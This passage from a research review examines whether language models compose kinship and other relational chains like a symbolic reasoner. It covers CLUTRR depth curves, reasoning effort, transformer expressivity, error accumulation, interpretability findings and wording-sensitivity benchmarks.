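| k = 2 to 3, mean of four sets | 33.3 | 39.2 | 21.8 |
| Mean of all six sets | 25.5 | 32.1 | 23.0 |

The R1-style model wrote 8.1 million tokens and the puzzle-trained model about 11,000. The two long-chain sets contain 2,194 stories between them, so the puzzle-trained model can have written little more than the answers. Helff and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, and on average it is. But the R1-style model did best on the two long-chain sets, where written steps should matter most. Its accuracy was low on every set, so the results are better evidence of how many tokens long workings use than of what they can achieve.

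Helff and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, on the train puzzles. Its score rose from 9.7 out of 20 at low effort to 12.0 at the default and 14.2 at high effort, while the tokens it used for 1,000 puzzles rose from 1.2 million to 4.9 million and then 13.1 million. At high effort, it therefore solved about 46% more puzzles than at low effort but used about eleven times as many tokens. Higher effort didn't always help. Raising o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, from default to high effort increased its accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 13% to 21% but lowered it on medium ones from 52% to 40%.

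When Helff and colleagues sorted the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter R1-style model by length, 96% of the shortest tenth were correct and all of the longest three-tenths were wrong. They take this as a sign that long reasoning tends to go off course. Some long outputs do, ending in repetition. But harder puzzles also need longer reasoning, so the pattern would appear to some extent even if length itself caused no errors.

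### Questions that one path cannot settle

CLUTRR is well suited to written step-by-step reasoning because a single path leads to the answer. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tested questions that may need several paths. Some are about regions of space and others about intervals of time. If region A touches B from outside and B partly overlaps C, then A may be apart from C, touch it, partly overlap it or lie inside it. Each path rules out some relations, and the solver has to find the one that every path allows.

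The prompt contained the full composition table and a list of the true relations, so the models had no story to read and no rules to recall. With nine relations on each path, the OpenAI reasoning model o3-mini gave these percentages of correct answers, on 50 questions per entry:

| Paths to combine | Regions | Time intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 |
| 2 | 48 | 44 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |

The first row is the closest to a family chain. If any mistake made the final answer wrong, 90% accuracy over eight compositions would put c at about 0.987, and 78% would put it at about 0.969. GPT-4, with the path and a library of family rules in its prompt, got only 54% of nine-relation questions right. The tasks differ, and some region and time questions are easy because every link on a path but one means "identical to", so the remaining relation is the answer. The models used this shortcut when they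 noticed it. Even so, o3-mini applied a table along a single path far more reliably than GPT-4 applied the family rules.

With more paths, its accuracy fell quickly. Khalid and colleagues could not see o3-mini's full working, but they examined that of two small open models trained to imitate R1. The share of paths they found dropped sharply as the number of paths increased, and the smaller model wrote less when there were more paths to combine. Both scored near chance on most questions, whereas specialised neural networks that had learned the table from examples were almost always right. Khalid and colleagues warn that newer reasoning models may soon make their findings obsolete.

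Family questions can also depend on facts that lie off the path. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoRA, a benchmark built from family and everyday relations. In one example, Mary's son John lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Under the rules, anyone with a schoolmate is underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. Eve isn't on any path between Mary and Rome, but the conclusion depends on her being John's schoolmate.

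Das and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all the rules and two worked examples. It was almost always right when every fact it needed lay on a path between the two things in the question. When three facts lay off the path, its accuracy dropped sharply, and it answered none of the questions with seven inference steps correctly. It did slightly better on some longer questions, which the researchers attributed to shortcuts. The smaller o4-mini did slightly worse overall.

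Some symbolic pipelines would fail here too. Chen and Ma's program composes the relations along one path, and Path-of-Thoughts passes its solver only the facts on a path, so both would discard the fact about Eve. LLM-ASP is designed to give its solver every fact in the story. If it had NoRA's rules and extracted the facts correctly, it would reach the right answer, because Das and colleagues used the same solver, Clingo, to produce the benchmark's answers.

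## Whether step-by-step prompting behaves like a symbolic reasoner

A program with a composition table applies the same rules to every family and every chain. A prompted model may work quite differently, even though its written steps can look much like the program's and its accuracy on short chains can be nearly as high. Accuracy alone rarely shows whether the model is using the same method.

### Four tests, and what a depth curve can measure

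Composing relations with a table has four properties that researchers can look for in a prompted model:

- A rule gives the same result wherever it applies. If a brother's daughter is a niece in the first step, she is also a niece in the ninth.
- Accuracy doesn't depend on the names, the order of the sentences or the choice between equivalent wordings.
- Errors per step don't become more common as the chain grows.
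- The written steps bring about the answer, so changing a step changes what follows from it.

A falling depth curve is little evidence for or against most of these. An entirely symbolic program with the right table would also lose accuracy as k grows if a hardware fault spoiled 2.6% of its lookups at random, the error rate estimated earlier for GPT-5.4's written steps. It would get all nine compositions right 79% of the time at k = 10, but all 29 right only 47% of the time at k = 30.

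The shape of the accuracy curve is relevant to the third test. If the error rate per step is constant, each added relation multiplies accuracy by the same factor. A shrinking factor therefore suggests that steps are becoming less reliable, although lucky guesses, redundant sibling links and faulty stories can also change the curve's shape. GPT-5.4's CLUTRR scores fit a constant error rate from k = 2 to 10, so the model passes this test, but only over a short range.

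The other three tests need different experiments. A model could produce a smooth average curve even if it handled "niece" well in one wording and badly in another, or if its answer was fixed before it wrote the steps.

### What written steps make possible

These language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers before producing each new piece. A model that answers immediately therefore has the same number of layers for ten relations as for two. Each written step gives it another pass through those layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute, depending on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

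| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite automaton can compute, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The first row comes from earlier work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results agree with it. The advantage in the third row depends on the unproved but widely held conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class, NC¹.

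A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and uses a table to move among a fixed set of states. Reducing a family path from the left works the same way. If the current state is "son" and the next relation is "son", the new state is "grandson". Writing one relation per link is therefore enough in principle. Finding the path may take more steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a directed graph leads to another uses a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length.

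These results don't show that a model needs written steps to solve CLUTRR. They concern inputs of unlimited length, and a large enough network could answer every question up to ten links directly. Kinship is probably not one of the hard cases either. The standard hard case is tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles, which loses no information because each shuffle can be undone. Combining family relations loses information at many steps, since a label like "grandson" doesn't show whether the relation runs through a son or a daughter.

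The results also do not show that a trained model follows such a procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal construct suitable networks by hand, with idealised attention (the mechanism that selects relevant earlier text) and a slightly altered design, and training may lead to a different procedure.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state in written steps. The network could solve problems much longer than those it trained on if exactly one action led from any state to any other. If many actions did, as with shuffles, distracting clauses diluted its attention and limited it to a constant multiple of the training length. Training it repeatedly on its own longer solutions then doubled the solvable length at each stage.

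Kinship fits neither kind of task because many compositions of family relations cannot be undone, so the theorem doesn't predict how accuracy on CLUTRR changes with depth. The theorem does show that a network can learn a correct step-by-step method and still fail to apply it over many steps.

### Matching fragments of earlier solutions

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known case against symbolic behaviour, argues that transformers solve multi-step problems largely by matching parts of them to computations seen in training. For example, a model might have learned that "brother's daughter's brother" tends to go with "nephew", without applying a rule at each link. Such a model would do well on common sequences of relations and badly on long, unfamiliar ones.

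Dziri and colleagues tested language models on long multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two adjacent ones. They represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. GPT-3, after further training on about 1.8 million multiplication examples, was almost perfect on problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training on worked steps instead of answers alone didn't help with the larger ones.

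They also checked how often the calculations needed for each test problem appeared in the training data, and found that they appeared much more often for the problems GPT-3 got right. This is the most direct evidence for fragment matching, but it is a correlation, and a system that was learning general rules would also learn best the rules it had practised most.

Dziri and colleagues' analysis of errors is harder to interpret. They distinguish local errors, in which the model gets a step wrong despite correct inputs, from propagation errors, in which it does the step correctly but starts from a wrong result. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, which they take as a sign that the models could do single steps but not combine them. But the program with a hardware fault would show the same pattern, because after one bad lookup, every later result on the chain is likely to be wrong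 even if the program does each later step correctly.

Another of their findings is much harder to reconcile with a noisy symbolic procedure. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working with at least one error. Faulty working rarely leads to the right product by chance, so the model must have been getting many answers partly by some means other than the written steps, and it therefore fails the fourth test. Chen and Ma's results with newer models on CLUTRR point the other way, since correcting the written steps made the final answers more accurate.

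*Faith and Fate* also includes a proof that errors accumulate. Let e be the chance of spoiling a correct result at one step and q the chance of returning to the correct result from a wrong one. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then:

sₙ = (1 − e − q) × sₙ₋₁ + q

Accuracy falls towards q / (q + e), where e is the chance of making an error at each step and q is the chance of recovering from one. This limit is close to zero if recoveries are very rare, as Dziri and colleagues think they are in their tasks, where different inputs seldom give the same output. Recovery is more likely with family relations. For example, a model that mistakes someone's brother for a sister will still correctly call the sibling's son a nephew. With e = 0.026 and q = 0.05, accuracy is 83% after nine compositions and eventually levels off at about 66%.

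Dziri and colleagues point out that the proof applies to any method that is accurate but not perfect. It therefore also applies to a faulty symbolic program, so it can't be used to distinguish such a program from a pattern matcher.

To answer a ten-relation question directly, a model that matches fragments of its training data would need to have seen something like the whole sequence. With a chain of thought, it needs to match only one pair of relations at a time, and CLUTRR uses just 62 composition rules. Matching pairs reliably amounts to looking them up in a table, so such a model should fail mainly by choosing the wrong pair or losing its place. GPT-3 failed on larger problems even after training on worked steps, which suggests that something like this does happen.

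*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) responds to this account with an experiment in which pieces of knowledge appear only separately in training. Transformers could connect the pieces at test time when the prompt included worked examples with written steps, which the study attributes to an underlying program they had learned. But this ability emerged only as the test data became more similar to the training data, so the dispute may be partly about how much similarity a model needs.

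### Whether errors per step grow with length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), a different group from CLUTRR's creators, argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models fail on long but simple tasks because they make mistakes in carrying out a plan, not because they cannot reason. Their test supplies both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt includes a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

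Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so the error rate was not constant.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy dropped as the researchers added more wrong answers to the history, so earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3's reasoning versions were unaffected, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to earlier answers.

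This would clearly fail the third test, but it would barely show up in a family-relation depth curve. If a model goes wrong at the third composition, its answer is probably wrong already, and further mistakes at the sixth and seventh make little difference. Researchers would have to grade the individual steps to see the effect.

The same study measured how many steps a model can complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four. DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

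Small differences in reliability have large effects at that scale. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.974, the estimate for GPT-5.4 on CLUTRR, a model completes about 26 compositions before its chance of a perfect run falls to half. Halving the error rate would double that number. GPT-5's far lower error rate on sums suggests that the difficulty with family relations does not lie only in carrying a result forward, although the models, prompts and tasks all differ. Errors at ten links also do not show a general limit on reasoning length, since GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,000 steps on the sums. Longer reasoning was also certified in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, on a computer-checked proof of 17 million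 lines that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude.

### How transformers use their layers on longer chains

Curth and colleagues looked inside transformers as they solved CLUTRR stories. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the model had to supply the relation as the next word. Because the model wrote no intermediate steps, it had to compose the relations in one pass through its layers. If it composed them one after another, it might need more layers for longer chains.

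The researchers used two methods. The logit lens converts the network's internal state after each layer into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers, to show at which layer the right relation first appears. Causal patching uses two stories that differ in one relation. The researchers copy the internal state for a single word at a single layer from the first story into the second. If the model then gives the first story's answer, information about the changed relation must have been passing through that word at that layer.

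Models with up to 14 billion parameters and no special training on the task showed limited evidence of using more layers for longer chains. In some of the larger ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and were inaccurate at every length. Patching showed that information about a relation generally started to spread to later words sooner in longer stories.

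Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They renamed everyone "Person1", "Person2" and so on to prevent the models from memorising families by name. They changed all the weights in some models and made only small adjustments to the attention layers in others (a method called LoRA). With both methods, the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on.

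The fully retrained models looked more like step-by-step reasoners because their correct answers appeared later in the network for longer chains, but they lost accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 relations. The LoRA models kept their accuracy on those chains, even though their answers appeared at about the same layer regardless of length. Using more layers for longer chains is therefore not a reliable sign of systematic generalisation. Curth and colleagues suggest that full retraining had taught the models to use all their layers on the training lengths, leaving no extra layers for longer chains.

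The LoRA models may not have been composing every relation either. They paid less attention to sibling relations, which are often redundant in long stories, than to parent or uncle relations. Skipping siblings is faster and often gives the same answer, but a table-based program would look up the sibling rule like any other.

The patching results are less certain than the rest because the main experiment used at most 30 stories per setting, and these consisted almost entirely of sibling links. The study also covers only answers given without written steps. In a chain of thought, each pass through the network may need to complete only a single composition, which is much easier.

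### Changing the words but not the problem

Kinship makes it easy to test the second property, because the rules stay the same whatever the relations are called. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave models 500 pairs of kinship problems. The two problems in each pair had the same structure, but one used familiar relation words and the other used made-up words with explicit definitions. A program would score the same on both. The models scored higher with the familiar words, by 35.6 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, 26.6 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 12.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 5.4 for Qwen3.8-Max.

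Even a noisy symbolic procedure could produce some of this gap, because it would have to look up the definition of each made-up word and could make an error each time. GPT-4 likewise had trouble finding the right rule in a library included in its prompt. Still, a gap of more than 30 points suggests that the model relied heavily on what it had learned about ordinary family words. More reasoning and changes to the prompt's language could greatly reduce the gap, so Pashby does not regard it as a fixed limitation.

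Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made consistency across wordings the main measure. They argue that a model has a competence only if it answers correctly across a set of problems governed by the same rule, including larger problems and equivalent versions of each. Their problems are about people standing in a line. The prompt describes each neighbouring pair in random order, for example "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the first person is in front of the last, or the reverse. A matched version reshuffles the sentences and rewords some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

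In lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. This is weaker evidence against symbolic reasoning than it seems. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% over the two versions in those pairs, so random, independent errors would have left both answers right in about 53% of them. The faulty program would also fail this test.

Some wordings are consistently harder than others, which random errors don't explain. Replacing "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions from 93.1% to 70.9%, averaged over all lengths, but raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 81.4% to 86.2%. With "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although only half the correct answers were "yes".

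Reshuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Stating every relation in the opposite direction lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort. This matches Chen and Ma's finding on CLUTRR that three-quarters of GPT-5.4's detected errors were missing inversions. In both tasks, the direction of a relation causes far more errors than one would expect from a program, which treats the two directions as the same fact.

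Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with made-up comparatives (words used like "taller"). With made-up directions, its accuracy on the reworded questions was only 54.6%, barely above chance, even though the prompt explained how to reverse the directions.

A model trained to apply a rule to some relation words may still fail to apply it to others. After supervised training on other relation words, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on those relations but remained near chance on "front" and "behind". Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and consistent answers, raised its score on "front" and "behind" from 55.6% to 81.2%, also without training on those words. The two methods used different data and budgets, so these results don't establish that one is generally better.

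Reasoning effort removed most of GPT-5.4's inconsistency. The table shows percentages for "front" and "behind". "Agreement" means the model gave the same answer to both versions, whether right or wrong.

| Effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original | Reworded | Agreement | 2,048 people: original | Reworded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
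| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 very nearly passed the wording test for lines of up to 1,024 people. Its 29-point gap at 2,048 people can't be attributed to length alone, because Jiang and Zhai also presented those questions differently.

However, the questions don't necessarily require long reasoning. If Amy is at the front of the line, the only sentence that mentions her shows that she is in front of someone, and a model can answer from that sentence alone. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Their results are good evidence about sensitivity to wording but provide little evidence about how many relations a model can combine.

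### Problems that go beyond a single chain

In CLUTRR, a solver can choose each step by following the path between the two people in the question. That guidance is missing in NoRA, where a fact about a schoolmate off the path can determine where someone lives. Das and colleagues built NoRA with 284 rules, and its stories contain 30 to 75 facts about 20 to 50 people and places. They count how many facts in a derivation lie off every direct path between the two people or places in the question.

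A solver would apply the rules equally well whatever that count was, whereas o3's accuracy dropped sharply when the count reached three. But o3 may have had more trouble choosing the rules than applying them. On a path, the next relation narrows the choice to a few rules, while off the path the model has to work out which of dozens of side facts matter. NoRA therefore tests search as well as consistent rule use.

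Neural networks trained on NoRA did even worse on questions with off-path facts. One version of the Edge Transformer correctly answered 90% of questions like those in its training, but only 3.7% of those with at least three off-path facts. A system can thus compose paths well but be almost unable to use the same kind of rules in a different arrangement.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) instead varies relational complexity, the number of independent items a model must hold together to take one step. In one type of puzzle, each number in a grid equals the previous number in its row plus a fixed amount, so a solver needs only two items at once, however large the grid. In another, the last number in each row depends on all the others in that row, so relational complexity increases with the size of the grid.

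Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored at least 91% on the low-complexity puzzles, even in 30-by-30 grids. When the last number depended on the whole row, only GPT-5.2 beat guessing on 9-by-9 grids, with 21%, and all three failed on larger ones. When complexity stayed at four or five, the models became more accurate as the inputs grew, probably because larger inputs gave more examples of the rule. Size alone therefore did not cause the failures. On a biology task, average accuracy fell from 35% when a question involved four related organisms to 1% when it involved 25.

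Family composition is a low-complexity task by this measure, since each step combines two relations. On REL's account, length should therefore matter less for family questions than for problems that cannot be divided so neatly. But some of REL's hard puzzles can be divided too. For example, a solver can add up a row one number at a time, keeping track of only the running total and the next number. The models also had to discover the rule before using it, which family questions don't require. Raising the models' output limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens added only two or three points on two of the grid tasks, though GPT-5.4 used more than 16,000 reasoning tokens per reworded question on Jiang and Zhai's longest lines.

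### Three explanations for errors on family chains

Pattern matching explains the oldest results best, including GPT-3's flat depth curve on CLUTRR and the correct answers it sometimes reached through contradictory steps.

Familiarity with particular long sequences is a poorer explanation of recent models when they write out their steps. GPT-5.4's errors fit a roughly constant rate per relation, and familiarity would not easily produce such a regular decline in accuracy. Wrong rules made up only 16% of its detected mistakes, and its answers improved when a program corrected its written steps. Familiar words still matter, as Pashby's results show, but they matter least for the strongest models and less with more reasoning.

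A third explanation, that these models compose relations soundly but misread the stories, explains only part of their failures. Reading errors and faulty stories account for about 25 of the 40 points GPT-5.4 loses on the longest chains, more than composition errors do. But GPT-4 and o3-mini also made mistakes when they had no story to misread. GPT-4 failed on most ten-relation questions even with the correct path and a rule library, and o3-mini made mistakes along single paths even with a full composition table in its prompt.

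The evidence for the strongest models therefore best fits a procedure that follows rules but makes errors that are not random. These errors cluster around the direction of relations and depend on vocabulary, patterns that a faulty table lookup would not produce. The procedure also works far better when a path determines the next step than when the model has to find that step.

A direct test on CLUTRR would combine the methods of these studies. Researchers could take one set of family graphs with the same share of sibling links at every length, and present each graph with different names, sentence orders, directions and relation words. They could then change one relation in the model's written working, for example from "son" to "brother", and let the model continue. If the model used its steps as a program does, its answer would follow from the altered relation, even though the story supports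 a different answer.
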